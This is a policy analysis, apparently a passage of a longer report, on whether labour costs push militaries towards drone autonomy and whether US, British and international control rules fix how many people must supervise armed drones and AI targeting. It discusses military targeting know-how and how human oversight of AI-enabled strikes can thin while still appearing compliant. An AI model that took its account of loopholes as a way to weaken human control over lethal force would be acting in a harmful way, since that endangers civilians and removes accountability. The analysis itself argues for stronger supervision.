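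Even so large a raise would hardly change the case for automation. CBO put the cost of a typical officer at $180,500 in 2023. Basic pay made up 45 percent of that, and retirement contributions, which depend on basic pay, another 16 percent. An extra 2.4 percentage points on those two items adds about 1.5 percent to the officer's cost. In the example of multi-aircraft control, the purchase would pay for itself less than three months sooner.

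Recruiting has followed a different course from pay. In late 2023 CBO reported that service members' cash pay exceeded that of 90 percent of comparable civilians, well above the Pentagon's goal of the 70th percentile, but that the services were still having trouble recruiting. Olay (2025) reported for the Pentagon in *FY25 Sees Best Recruiting Numbers in 15 Years* that all the active-duty services had met their goals by fiscal 2025. The Army recruited 62,050 people against a goal of 61,000, although the Army Reserve reached only 75 percent of its goal. The improvement began in November 2024, five months before the special raise for junior members took effect, so that raise cannot be the whole reason.

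The recovery continued in 2026. Deseret News (2026) reported in July that the five services had reached 103 percent of their active-duty recruiting mission. The Air Force had signed up all 32,750 of its recruits for the year by April. Figures from the Department of War (2026) show that 24,359 had joined by the end of June, three more than planned. The Army was ahead of its goal for numbers but missed the department's benchmark for entrance-test scores. The services can therefore find enough people overall, at a price they are willing to pay, and still lack people with particular skills.

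When a force lacks specialists, a bonus is usually cheaper than a general raise. A 2025 Pentagon review, quoted by CRS, called basic pay "a blunt and costly instrument" and preferred targeted bonuses. Paying the Air Force's maximum bonus of $35,000 a year to all 1,652 pilots it wanted for remotely piloted aircraft in 2019 would have cost about $58 million, slightly more than the yearly $50 million assumed for maintenance in the automation example. But a bonus can't create instructors, and a lack of instructors was a large part of the Air Force's problem.

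### Two services on the same pay scale

The US Army and Air Force are a useful test because they flew similar aircraft and gave people of the same rank the same basic pay. According to CSIS, the Army used enlisted operators for its Gray Eagle, a relative of the Predator, while the Air Force used officers. CBO estimates that an enlisted member typically costs $110,400 a year, almost 40 percent less than an officer. If high labor costs drove automation, the Air Force should have automated first.

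The Army adopted point-and-click controls and automatic take-off and landing sooner than the Air Force. Automation may have saved the Army labor costs by letting lower-paid people do the job, but the Air Force had the same opportunity and more to gain from it. Their missions also differed, since the Army flew mostly in support of its own units in one area. Service traditions about who may be a pilot probably mattered more than either service's wage bill.

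The Army's latest budget request is also hard to reconcile with a simple substitution of equipment for soldiers. It raises discretionary procurement by 28.7 percent and military personnel funding by 5.3 percent, according to the U.S. Army's *Army unveils FY27 budget request focused on Soldiers and transformation*. The Army would thus have more equipment for each soldier, but also more soldiers. Janes reported that the active-duty force would grow by 15,000 to 469,000, and the Army National Guard by 3,300.

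CSIS found something similar in an earlier period of growth. Between fiscal 2016 and 2019 the US defense budget rose 12.7 percent after inflation, while the number of active-duty soldiers rose 1.9 percent and the number of Air Force aircraft fell slightly. Rising unit costs limited the number of machines as well as the number of people.

### Volunteers, conscripts and a country at war

If personnel costs push militaries towards autonomy, the effect should be clearest in Japan. It has an aging population and an all-volunteer force, so its military competes with civilian employers for a shrinking number of young people. In fiscal 2023, it recruited only about half the people it wanted. The year before, the government had decided to replace the army's attack and observation helicopters with drones. That decision fits this explanation, although Russia's helicopter losses in Ukraine had given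 Japan another reason for it.

South Korea should face less pressure from pay to adopt autonomy, because it conscripts most young men and for decades paid them very little. *Military Conscription, Foreign Policy, and Income Inequality* (Konstantinidis 2011) treats conscription as a hidden tax paid in labor, so most of the cost of a conscript falls on the young man and his future employer, and the defense ministry bears only a small part.

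Yet South Korea is also investing in uncrewed systems and automated border surveillance, because it is short of young men. Its armed forces shrank by about a fifth between 2019 and 2025. Births have fallen much further since today's conscripts were born, to less than one child per woman from 2018, and the children born since then will not reach military age until the late 2030s. South Korea has also raised conscripts' pay several times over, but higher pay cannot increase the number of 20-year-olds. A pay index would therefore not have predicted the country's push towards autonomy.

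Ukraine is short of soldiers because of deaths, injuries, exhaustion and reluctance to serve. In 2024 it lowered the minimum age for mobilization from 27 to 25, and it has kept most men of fighting age from leaving the country. It uses robots mainly to keep soldiers out of places where they are likely to die. In 2026 C4ISRNET published an interview with a former Ukrainian defense minister who was launching an "Army of Robots".

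However, most of Ukraine's small attack drones have each needed an operator. Ukraine has replaced some of its infantry and artillery with drone crews, who work further from the front, but the task still requires people. Ukraine's shortage of soldiers explains its large number of drones better than it explains its use of autonomy.

China and Russia are automating even though both can conscript. A reviewer of Caverley's book in an ISSF roundtable expected autocracies to prefer labor-intensive strategies, because their rulers can tax the poor or force them to serve. Russia's infantry assaults in Ukraine fit that expectation, but its mass production of long-range attack drones does not.

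Soldiers cost money even in countries that can conscript them. Russia has avoided a second mass mobilization since 2022 and relies on signing bonuses worth many times an average monthly wage. China fills most of its skilled posts with volunteers, who could take civilian jobs instead. Labor costs may therefore matter in both countries, which makes them weaker evidence against the thesis than they first seem. They are better evidence that rivalry matters. When *20YY* came out, an article in War on the Rocks argued that the robotics revolution would happen whether or not the United States moved first, because many other countries and some armed groups already had uncrewed vehicles.

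### Jamming, speed and lost aircraft

Work and Brimley also gave reasons for autonomy unrelated to pay. They expected it to be useful where reaction time is critical or the link to the operator is fragile. A planner trying to save money would automate different jobs.

| Reason for automating | Work that software takes over | Effect on the number of operators |
|---|---|---|
| Cost of people | Transit, routine watching, sorting video, clerical work | Fewer for each aircraft |
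| Shortage of people | The same work, and jobs that people avoid or do not survive | Fewer for each aircraft |
| Jamming | Navigation and the last part of an attack | Little change |
| Speed | Detecting and shooting at incoming missiles | Little change |
| Losses | Jobs aboard a vehicle that may not return | People move out of danger, and the total may rise |
| Numbers in the air | Coordinating many aircraft | More aircraft for each operator, but the total may rise |

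Jamming can make operators useless, whatever they cost. If an enemy cuts the radio link in the last few hundred meters before a target, more operators would not help, but software on board could finish the attack. Work and Brimley thought that better satellites and laser links would ease many worries about communications, but jamming has remained a constant problem in Ukraine. Common answers there include autonomous guidance for the last stretch and drones that an operator controls through a thin fiber-optic cable. Jamming therefore creates strong demand for a solution, but autonomy is only one of those available.

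Speed is the oldest reason for autonomy. Work and Brimley pointed to shipboard guns and land-based defenses that can already detect and shoot at incoming weapons automatically, since a missile may leave only seconds to respond. Navies don't buy the automatic mode to save on salaries, because a ship with such a gun still needs a crew to sail and maintain it.

For the Reaper, aircraft losses have cost far more than crews. At CBO's typical costs for an officer and an enlisted member, the ten pilots and ten sensor operators on one combat line cost about $2.9 million a year, or $175 million for 60 lines. Replacing the 45 lost Reapers at the basic price of $16 million each would cost $720 million, more than four years' compensation for all those crews. An air force under this pressure will look first for a cheaper aircraft.

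The Pentagon's notice for the Reaper's successor follows that order, with low cost ranked above a better operator-to-vehicle ratio. In the autumn of 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth announced an Autonomous Warfare Command, which C4ISRNET said was meant to fix an acquisition system that can't keep pace with technological change. Officials may have reasons they don't announce, but one who wanted to justify autonomy by lower staffing costs would have little reason to hide it.

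### Cheap drones and the need for operators

Cheap drones can raise the need for people even when each operator controls more aircraft. If a force went from 1,000 drones in the air at once to 10,000, and software let each operator control four instead of one, it would need 2,500 operators on shift instead of 1,000.

US training is already far behind this demand, by one former official's estimate. In 2026 Defense Daily reported Trent Emeneker's estimate that the Army and the Marine Corps were each training "dozens" of drone operators a year when they needed thousands. Emeneker, a former Defense Innovation Unit official who had overseen drone projects, said the Pentagon was concentrating on buying drones and paying less attention to training and the rest of what a drone force needs. "Thousands" is a wide range, but even 1,000 operators would be at least ten times as many as "dozens".

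The gap is mainly in training. If the Army needed 3,000 operators, they would make up about 5 percent of the 61,500 recruits it signed for fiscal 2026. To find them, the Army would need instructors, ranges, spare drones and a career path, which the Air Force lacked when it expanded its patrols, but it would not need to raise pay across the force. The Army's 2027 request would cut enlisted special pays, including reenlistment bonuses, from $1.17 billion to $1.02 billion.

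Cheap drones may strengthen the labor-substitution thesis later on. If a soldier uses one $500 attack drone on each of 220 working days, the drones cost $110,000 a year, about as much as the soldier. If each drone needs a team of two, the people cost twice as much as the machines. A commander facing those costs, or a shortage of trained teams, has good reason to want software that lets one team fly several drones. The thesis may therefore be right about small drones even though it exaggerates the effect for the Reaper, which needs expensive aircraft and a large ground staff for each patrol.

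### How much of the push cost can explain

Nobody has measured what share of military autonomy is due to personnel costs, and budgets don't record why a service bought a system. The evidence supports a share well under half for US forces as a whole. Cost per service member was flat or falling between about 2010 and 2021, while the Pentagon started Project Maven and the Air Force adopted automatic landing. Work and Brimley assumed falling defense budgets, but budgets have since become very large. CBO ranked the 2026 request, adjusted for inflation, as one of three peaks in the past 50 years. Pay growth cannot explain an expansion of autonomy that continued when pay growth stopped and budgets were large.

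How far personnel costs push militaries towards autonomy varies with the work. The cost and scarcity of staff together are probably the main reason for automating video analysis, transit flights and paperwork, where software replaces hours of labor. Scarcity seems to matter more than cost, since the Air Force wanted multi-aircraft control most when it couldn't fill its posts. Personnel costs explain almost none of the push towards autonomy in missile defense and in attacks carried out under jamming.

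Personnel costs could become a stronger reason to pursue autonomy after 2026. CBO treats the $113 billion from the 2025 budget law as a one-year increase, but pay raises are permanent. If the extra money ends, the services will face the squeeze that Work and Brimley described, about ten years later than they expected.

The reason for a proposal to add autonomy determines how many people it can safely remove. Software bought to guide a missile through jamming does not help an operator watch four villages. If a proposal is justified by jamming or speed but also cuts the number of operators, the staffing officer should ask for separate evidence that the remaining operators can do the work.

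## Checking what the control rules say about staffing

A staffing officer who asks for evidence that one crew can supervise four armed aircraft needs a rule that entitles them to it, and would naturally look in the rules on human control over lethal force. Those rules would settle a staffing question if they set the number of people at the controls, the number of vehicles per person, a minimum time for each decision or a limit on workload. The published US, British and international texts set none of these. Whether a thinly staffed force complies therefore depends on how its commanders and reviewers interpret words such as "appropriate".

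### What Directive 3000.09 demands

The main US rule is Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, issued in 2012 and revised in January 2023. The revised version, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), requires the services to design autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons so that commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of ...". It also requires the people who use these weapons to do so "with appropriate care", but sets no minimum time for that care.

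The design rules are mostly about the control screen. Trained operators must find it easy to understand, see the system's status and know how to switch functions on and off. The weapon must also complete its attack within the time and area that the commander and operator intended, or stop or refer back to the operator. The rules set no equivalent time limit for the operator.

The services must test weapons under realistic conditions, against an enemy who adapts. The directive includes human error and poor interaction between people and machines among the causes of failure, so a test team could count an overloaded operator's mistake as a system failure. But the team may choose how many aircraft to give that operator, and a pass with one aircraft still counts even if the service later plans to assign four.

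Each service must certify that its operators have learned the weapon's capabilities, limits and tactics. The Pentagon's personnel chief oversees this training, but the directive gives that official no role in deciding crew size. The working group that advises on new autonomous weapons includes lawyers, testers, acquisition officials and the Joint Staff's force-structure office, but not the personnel chief's office.

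Three senior officials must also approve a weapon before formal development, and again before the services field it, if, once activated, it can select and attack targets without further action by an operator.

| Weapon | Senior review |
|---|---|
| Semi-autonomous: attacks only targets that an operator has selected | No |
| Autonomous with an operator supervising, defending bases or crewed vehicles and ships against sudden or mass attack, and firing only at objects | No |
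| Autonomous with an operator supervising, defending deployed remotely piloted or autonomous craft, and firing only at objects | No |
| Autonomous, using non-lethal and non-physical force, such as jamming, against objects | No |
| Other autonomous weapons | Yes, twice |

When there is an urgent military need, the reviewing officials can ask the deputy secretary of defense to waive the review. A waiver does not remove the general requirement for human judgment.

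These procedures mostly do not apply to the Reaper. The directive excludes munitions that an operator guides manually, such as laser-guided ones, so it does not cover a Hellfire that a sensor operator steers with a laser. It does cover autonomous and semi-autonomous functions on armed, remotely operated aircraft. A Reaper whose crew used software to find and rank targets would probably be covered as a semi-autonomous weapon, which does not need senior review. The directive also excludes systems that are not weapons, probably including much of the software in the analysis cell.

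Giving each operator more aircraft would not by itself trigger a new review, even for an autonomous weapon that originally needed one. The directive requires a new review for substantial changes to the algorithms, missions, operating environments, targets or expected enemy countermeasures, but not for changes in staffing.

A planner who wants to resist such a change has better support in the combatant commanders' duty to use each weapon consistently with its testing, operator training, tactics and approval. If the service tested a weapon with one operator per aircraft and wrote that number into its tactics, a commander who assigned four aircraft to each operator would have trouble showing that this was consistent. But if the tactics left the number open, the commander could raise it without asking permission.

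The words "appropriate levels of human judgment" have not changed since the Department of Defense's *DoDD 3000.09* (2012). A Pentagon official called the 2023 revision "a clarification, not a major change", according to ASDNews' *DOD Updates Autonomy in Weapons System Directive* (2023). Human Rights Watch (2023) saw the revision as a missed opportunity to clear up the ambiguity, and the Arms Control Association also noted that the Pentagon had again left the phrase unexplained. Harvard Law School's Human Rights Clinic pointed out that the directive binds only the Defense Department, not the CIA, which has also used armed drones.

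### US policy in 2026

In April 2026 the Pentagon revised its joint targeting doctrine, the official procedures by which US forces choose what to attack. Bloomberg obtained a copy of the unpublished document, and NDTV republished Bloomberg's report. A new chapter on the future of targeting describes current practice as "human in the loop", with a person initiating each action. It predicts a move to "systems where AI initiates actions with human monitoring" and suggests that the speed of war may require completely autonomous systems.

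The change from initiating attacks to monitoring them matters for staffing because attacks no longer have to wait for a person to start each one, so the system can produce them faster than anyone can check them. According to the doctrine, AI was expected to increase the tempo of operations. Under the same doctrine, staff should not rely on AI output without human oversight, and commanders remain responsible for obeying the law of war. Bloomberg reported no limit on how much one person may monitor.

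The chapter is a forecast and does not by itself authorize fielding such a weapon. The Pentagon told Bloomberg that a human is "always in the loop for critical operational decisions" and that its AI does not select or strike targets on its own. Even if that is accurate, one person approving a long queue of strikes would fit that description as well as a full crew would.

President Trump's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (White House, 2026), dated June 5, gave the Pentagon 90 days, until September 3, to update Directive 3000.09 and ordered a review every year after that. No public report of a new version had appeared by early December, so the 2023 text seems to be the latest one available. But the Pentagon had kept its April doctrine quiet, so anyone relying on the directive should first check whether a replacement exists.

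The memorandum gives some indication of what an update might contain. It requires AI systems to be "controllable", which it defines as the ability to monitor a system's operation and results and to correct it as needed. This definition covers what the equipment permits but not whether the operator has time to use it, so a system could count as controllable whether its operator has one aircraft or forty. The sections on people cover hiring AI specialists and training staff to use AI. The memorandum also directs agencies to remove "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment", and a service that wanted fewer operators could try to describe a staffing minimum as one of these barriers.

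The Pentagon has had trouble following its existing guidance. In October 2026 GAO reported on ten of the department's more than 300 AI projects, including some that identify targets. Four of the ten officials it surveyed said their project's requirements did not align with the Pentagon's principles for responsible AI, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). Three did not know whether anyone would monitor their project continuously after deployment. The office that helps teach these principles had filled three of its ten posts. A survey of ten projects can't show how common such problems are, but officials who don't know whether a system will be monitored are unlikely to have worked out how many people the monitoring would need.

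### The Senate's attempt to write the rule into law

In June 2026 the Senate Armed Services Committee included requirements for human control in its draft of the annual defense bill. The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (2026) reported that the text repeats the requirement for appropriate human judgment and adds "ultimate human responsibility over the use of force". The draft is more specific than the directive about how systems must support this. They would have to let human operators supervise them, give those operators adequate monitoring data, and include ways to intervene, stop an attack or return to manual control. They would also have to keep records of the data and logic behind target selection.

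These provisions come closer to a staffing requirement than anything in the directive, because they call for human supervision. But the reported text sets no limit on how many weapons one person could supervise. The committee also urged the Pentagon to "maximize uses" of the technology.

The draft would probably be more useful after an attack than before it. An investigator could compare the target records with the approval times to see how long an operator took over each decision. The committee also wanted a central record of failures, unintended behavior and near misses. If officials also recorded how many aircraft each operator was supervising, they could eventually learn whether incidents become more common as that number rises. The bill gives testing duties to the Pentagon's operational test office, whose budget the administration had proposed to cut by two-thirds.

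The provision would make the directive's review process law, but senior officials can still approve autonomous weapons under that process. The provision's main effect would be to stop a defense secretary from dropping the requirement by rewriting a policy document. O'Shaughnessy and Oyer (2026), in *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’*, probably overstated its effect when they described it as effectively overriding the June memorandum by keeping humans in the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it.

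The committee approved the bill by 18 votes to 9. Sen. Mark Kelly, a sponsor of the human-responsibility language, voted against the whole bill because of its cost and the war with Iran. The final bill was still unsettled in October, when the National Law Review's *Pentagon Seeks to Advance Autonomous Warfare Through Project Agincourt* discussed another Senate proposal, for a robotics command. Defense Daily's *Pentagon Sets Milestones For Establishing AUTOWARCOM, As NDAA Support Looks Tenuous* suggests that Congress had still not settled the bill in early December. The human-responsibility provisions will not be binding until both chambers agree on a text and the president signs it.

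### Britain, the Red Cross and the treaty talks

The British Ministry of Defence's 2022 policy on artificial intelligence required "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets. People can meet this requirement by supervising the weapon in real time or by setting its operating limits in advance. A British commander could therefore comply without anyone watching the weapon when it attacks. The policy contains no operator-to-vehicle ratio.

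The International Committee of the Red Cross wants stricter limits. According to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation* (2026), it is seeking a treaty that bans unpredictable autonomous weapons and those that directly target people, and restricts the rest. Its 2021 position listed possible restrictions on the kinds of target and on where, for how long, over how wide an area and at what scale forces may use such weapons. It also called for effective human supervision and the ability to intervene in time.

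A limit on scale could become a staffing rule if it capped the number of attacks one person may supervise, but the Red Cross did not propose a number. To intervene in time, an operator must first notice the problem, which participants in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation were slow to do. A state could accept the Red Cross's principle and still argue for years over whether a particular operator could meet it.

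The treaty talks take place under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons, a 1980 agreement with 128 member states. Drafts that government experts discussed in 2025 called for context-appropriate human judgment and control, and for limits on targets, duration, area and scale, without giving numbers. The experts later agreed on the elements of a possible instrument but left its legal status open, according to News' *Why is the world struggling to regulate ‘killer robots’?* (2026).

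The convention's Review Conference, which ended in Geneva on November 21, 2026, gave the experts two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should be binding. About 100 countries had wanted binding rules soon, but the United States, Russia and Israel opposed this, according to Khaama Press' *UN Talks on Killer Robots End Without Binding Agreement*. Decisions require consensus, so one country can block a text. The Red Cross regretted a missed opportunity, and the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible.

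Even a strong treaty might not cover remotely piloted aircraft. The talks concern weapons that select and attack targets without human intervention, and A News gives the remotely operated drone as an example of a system that may leave those decisions entirely to a person. The treaty would therefore not normally cover a tired crew operating one Reaper, or a crew operating four.

### One strike under three workloads

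Suppose a surveillance aircraft has watched a truck beside a farmhouse for an hour, and someone must decide whether to approve a missile strike. The video, the rules of engagement and the missile are the same in each case, but the staffing differs.

A crew with one aircraft could have followed the truck for the whole hour, but a crew dividing its time equally among four would have watched it for 15 minutes and might have missed a family climbing in. An operator who receives 20 requests an hour has three minutes for each, or about two if the operator stays below the 70 percent workload at which performance tends to fall. If a proper check takes four minutes, 20 checks take 80 minutes, so the operator has to shorten the checks, let requests wait or pass some to a colleague, if there is one.

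| Rule | Does it cover these three approvals? | Where a difference could count |
|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 | Partly. It leaves out the laser-guided missile but can cover targeting functions on the aircraft | Testing and tactics, if they fix the number of aircraft |
| April 2026 doctrine | Yes, for US forces | The warning against over-reliance on AI |
| June 2026 memorandum | Only the AI systems involved | No clear place |
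| Senate draft | Only if it becomes law, and then for the systems it covers | Supervision duties, and records after the strike |
| British policy | Only for weapons that identify, select and attack targets | The meaning of "context-appropriate" |
| Red Cross proposals and treaty drafts | Normally no, because a person approves each strike | Limits on scale, if the operator only monitors |
| Law of war | Yes | Whether the attacker took feasible precautions |

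Directive 3000.09 draws a sharper distinction when the operator's role changes. If the operator must approve every request, the system is semi-autonomous and avoids senior review. If it attacks unless the operator objects, it is autonomous and, outside the exempt categories, must go through the review twice. A service can therefore avoid the review by requiring the operator's approval, even if the operator has only ten seconds to give it. An autonomous weapon would face much closer examination even if a rested operator watched it throughout. The directive classifies weapons by who selects the target, which is a poor guide to how much attention the target receives.

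The general law of war comes closest to distinguishing between the three approvals. It already applies to every strike and requires attackers to tell civilians from fighters, avoid disproportionate harm and take feasible precautions. A lawyer could argue that a commander who had spare crews but sent 20 requests an hour to one operator had failed to take a feasible precaution. But the word "feasible" also helps a short-staffed force, because fewer checks are practicable with fewer people. The lawyer's argument would be strongest against a commander who had caused the shortage by cutting crews.

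No outside body would normally make that argument before the strike. It would come up in any later investigation, and investigators would need to know what else the operator was doing during those minutes.

### Why the drafters left numbers out

In a 2018 paper for the Geneva talks, the US government called the term "appropriate" flexible because no single level of human judgment suits every situation. The right level could differ between weapons, kinds of warfare and even functions of the same weapon. The government said the aim was for machines to help commanders and operators carry out their intentions, which more manual control would not always achieve.

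The variety of weapons under Directive 3000.09 is a good argument against setting a single numerical limit for all of them. The directive covers guns that defend a ship against missiles as well as software that picks targets for an attack on a village. A minimum of five minutes per decision would make the guns useless, because the missile would arrive first. A maximum of one aircraft per operator might waste people on aircraft in transit.

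The argument is weaker against setting a number for each weapon and task. The directive already treats the defense of a ship differently from other attacks, so its drafters could write separate rules for separate jobs. They also accepted the need for numerical thresholds for the machine. The Pentagon's research chief has to oversee the setting of minimum thresholds of risk and reliability for autonomous functions, but nobody has to set one for the operator's workload.

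The omission was probably deliberate. When the Pentagon issued the first version in 2012, the Air Force was already short of crews, and one pilot had flown four Predators over Nevada seven years earlier. Paul Scharre, who later blamed the service's priorities for the shortage, led the group that drafted the directive, according to the introduction to Scharre (2023), *DoD Autonomous Weapons Policy*. The directive was meant to reduce the risk of weapons attacking the wrong target after a failure, and its drafters may have thought each service should decide its own crew sizes.

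International negotiators have another reason to avoid numbers. After more than a decade, they have not agreed whether the rules should be binding, and a ratio would give each of 128 countries another point to dispute. They would also have to agree on who counts as a supervisor, and governments could disagree about sensor operators, analysts and standby pilots.

Some proposals would set numerical limits, and the services already use numerical staffing standards. But the Air Force's ten crews per combat line is a manpower standard, not a control rule, and the Air Force could meet it even if each crew flew four aircraft.

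## Judging whether budget pressure will reduce supervision

The control rules leave staffing to the services, so a force could meet all of them and still give its operators too little time to supervise. The argument that budget pressure will bring this about has five steps:

1. Supervising weapons takes people.
2. Those people are scarce or costly.
3. Control rules do not fix how many of them there must be.
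4. The officials who set staffing gain from the savings and do not bear the cost of rare errors.
5. Supervision will therefore shrink while the force still appears to meet the rules.

Different people have argued for different steps in the case that budget pressure will reduce supervision. Work and Brimley wrote in 2014 that rising personnel costs would push the US military towards uncrewed systems. Paul Scharre blamed the Air Force's long crew shortage on its leaders' priorities. Anna Mysyshyn, a Ukrainian researcher on AI governance, came close to the conclusion at a congressional hearing in September 2026, though she was worried about speed rather than cost. According to Military Times' *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* (2026), she told the Tom Lantos Human Rights Commission that "the approval button alone does not demonstrate the control".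 She questioned whether someone supervising several AI-enabled systems could spot a wrong recommendation and step in before it caused harm.

### Supervision takes people

The evidence for this step is strong when crews are carrying out attacks or watching people on the ground. The Air Force requires a second person throughout a Reaper attack, and participants in Cummings and Mitchell's simulation often failed to notice that one of their four aircraft needed attention. The evidence is weak for transit flights, where one operator can probably manage several aircraft.

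The Uruzgan strike showed that having more people watch does not guarantee a better decision. But the screeners there did report a child, and cutting them to save money would have meant losing that report.

Automation could also let fewer people do the same job by freeing their attention. The Civilian Protection Center of Excellence, which trains and advises US commands on avoiding civilian deaths, has built an AI assistant that analyzes data about the civilians in an area. According to The Intercept's *Hegseth’s War Department Slashed Civilian Protection Staff, Brought in AI Assessments* (2026), the assistant cut the time needed to produce civilian assessments by 97 percent in an Army training exercise. Some targeting experts also hope for automated checks of targets against public sources such as Google Maps, NDTV reported. Such a check might have helped at the school in Minab, where outdated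 intelligence was to blame, according to early reports of the unpublished investigation.

The 97 percent figure measures speed in one exercise and doesn't show how accurate the assessments would be in war. Faster work also frees staff attention only if the center keeps its staff, and it went from 40 people in January 2025 to nine by the end of that year. On paper, nine people working 33 times as fast could produce about seven times as many assessments as 40 people had, but only nine people would be left to check the results or question a commander's plan.

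Joseph Chapa, a former officer who studies military ethics, raised a different problem at the September hearing. Software that works by statistical inference can give very different answers after small changes in its data, and people may struggle to work out how a complex system reached a recommendation. A second supervisor would add little if neither supervisor could tell why the software had chosen a building. Chapa wanted special training for staff who work with targeting systems, which a short-staffed unit would find hard to fit in.

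### People are scarce or costly

Pilot shortages are better documented than cost as a source of pressure to give each operator more aircraft. The Air Force was short of pilots for years when its cost per service member did not rise. But shortages can end, and the Air Force says its own has.

Officials can create staff shortages themselves. GAO's *Civilian Workforce* (2026) found that 22 of the Pentagon's 40 components had planned to reduce their civilian staff in at least one fiscal year between 2023 and 2025. The department then made much deeper cuts. MeriTalk's *GAO*, a news summary of the audit, put the 2025 reduction at more than 78,000 civilians, or about 10 percent, compared with a goal of 5 to 8 percent. The department froze hiring and let people resign with full pay until the end of September.

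Civilians do not fly armed patrols, but they do much of the testing, training and maintenance behind them. The Pentagon cut these posts while its budget was growing, so the cuts are poor evidence that a lack of money reduces staffing. They also mean that a large budget does not guarantee a supervisor's post. There is good evidence that people with particular skills have been scarce in particular years, but weaker evidence that the cost of people drives staffing decisions.

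### Control rules do not fix staffing

This step has the best evidence, because anyone can check that the published texts set no staffing numbers.

One objection to the view that budget pressure will reduce supervision is that command responsibility and legal review apply regardless of staffing. A commander who left one exhausted operator to approve a long queue of strikes might be held responsible.

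Command responsibility usually matters only after a mistake, and a legal review of a new weapon doesn't consider how many people will be on duty next year. Lawyers and approving officials also have limited time. In September 2026 Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth told the services to complete legal reviews of counter-drone weapons within 10 days of receiving the necessary information, according to ExecutiveGov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment*. Commanders must weigh the risk of delay, and any official who rejects a request must sign an explanation and send it to a task force, which probably makes refusing more work than agreeing.

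The order covers weapons for shooting down drones, which usually put fewer civilians at risk than a strike on a village. It also contains a principle that is useful to a staffing officer. The Pentagon counts a delivered system as a success only if operators can use it lawfully and safely, which includes having the right personnel and training. The principle does not specify how many people are needed.

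### Cuts to the operational test office

Realistic testing, which Directive 3000.09 requires, is another safeguard because it could show that one operator cannot supervise four aircraft. The Office of the Director, Operational Test and Evaluation, independently checks whether the services have tested major weapons properly. In May 2025 Hegseth ordered deep cuts to that office.

| Measure | Before | After |
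|---|---|---|
| Authorized civilian posts | 126 | 30 ordered, but 45 by September 2025 |
| People on staff | 94, including 12 military | 46 ordered, including 15 military |
| Weapon programs under oversight | 265 in fiscal 2024 | 173 in fiscal 2025 |

The staff numbers come from Military Times' *Hegseth cuts Pentagon’s testing office in half, appoints new leader* (2025). The other two rows come from Military Times' *Pentagon’s push to field weapons faster risks outrunning its own oversight* (2026), which reported GAO's findings. Accounts of the cut range from about half to three-quarters, depending on whether it is measured against the people actually at work or the authorized posts.

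The office now oversees fewer programs, but each post covers nearly four (173 programs across 45 posts), up from about two (265 across 126). The increase is smaller if measured from the 82 civilians actually on staff, who covered about three programs each.

In GAO's *Weapon Systems Testing* (2026), staff who assess individual programs said they had taken on more programs, programs outside their expertise, or both. They thought this increased the risk of weapons reaching troops with undocumented faults. Hegseth had also ended contractor support within seven days, and a work stoppage on one support contract disrupted access to test data for about two months. Their office closed its section for emerging technologies and other subjects, but added staff for cyber and space.

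GAO identified a risk but did not find that a faulty weapon had reached troops. Some programs had left the list because their testing was complete or the Pentagon had canceled them. Hegseth's memo projected $300 million in annual savings, and he has since argued that taking more risk in buying weapons reduces the risk to troops in combat. That argument is serious when soldiers lack a weapon they need, but it does not help establish how many weapons one operator can supervise. With fewer specialists, the office is less likely to investigate that question.

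The cuts have also made outside checks harder. By August 2026 the office had put its annual reports behind a Defense Department access-card login, although the law requires it to publish them online, according to Military Times' *Pentagon scraps public weapons testing reports amid oversight concerns* (2026). An official told Federal News Network that adversaries could use AI to find US weaknesses in the reports. That concern may be genuine, but a staffing officer outside the Pentagon can no longer look up how a weapon performed with a given crew.

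Another reversal is possible. By June 2026 the office was analyzing its workload after questions from Congress, and GAO asked lawmakers to consider whether the director has enough authority over the office's staffing. Democrats won both houses in November, and Senator Jack Reed, who called the cuts "reckless and damaging", is in line to chair the Senate Armed Services Committee, according to Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026).

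### Who gains from a cut

The step about incentives is harder to test, because officials rarely explain a staffing cut by saying who will take the blame if it goes wrong. Suppose, for example, that a force carries out 500 strikes a year and makes one grave error in every 5,000. If a commander cuts the supervisors and the error rate doubles, the chance of at least one grave error during a two-year posting rises from 18 to 33 percent. The commander still has a two-in-three chance of saving the money and finishing the posting without a grave error. Over ten years the force would expect two grave errors instead of one, a difference too small to prove that the cut was responsible.

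In 2015 the Air Force cut the number of patrols instead of stretching its crews further, then set a minimum of ten crews per patrol. It had also declined to adopt early multi-aircraft control, which could have reduced the number of pilots it needed by hundreds. These choices count against the idea that budget pressure will reduce supervision, because a service interested only in savings would have done the opposite.

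But the damage from understaffing in 2015 was common and visible. The Air Force was losing pilots and patrols, so its leaders felt the effects of the shortage themselves. Their response is good evidence that a service will protect its staffing when understaffing harms the service, but little evidence that it will do so when the harm falls on people under surveillance. The rejection of multi-aircraft control is weak evidence either way, because the Air Force's reasons are unknown.

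A more recent case suggests that pressure to cut can come from the top of the department rather than from commanders. In early 2025 Hegseth asked the most senior US commanders about cutting the staff who help prevent and investigate civilian deaths. ProPublica's *Top Commanders Told Hegseth Not to Cut Civilian Protection Program, Poll Showed*, which drew on memos and anonymous officials, described three options: cut 65 percent of the staff, keep only a small office in Washington or end the program. Nine commanders chose the 65 percent cut, the smallest of the three, and two asked to keep everything.

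Central Command, which runs US operations in the Middle East, wanted to keep all 16 people on its team and said it needed at least nine. It warned in a memo that cuts would raise the risk of misidentifying targets. When the war with Iran began, the team had one person left. The Intercept puts the original team at 10 but also reports that one person remained. Across the department, the number of such staff fell from just under 200 to about two dozen, some of them part-time.

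These commanders, who would have to live with the consequences of a bad strike, resisted, but an official further from the operations overruled them. That fits the incentive argument if the argument is about senior officials, but money was probably not the main motive. The program cost about $80 million a year, less than 0.01 percent of the 2026 defense request, and Hegseth regarded its focus on civilians as "woke". So the case is better evidence that such posts are easy to cut than that budget pressure leads to cuts.

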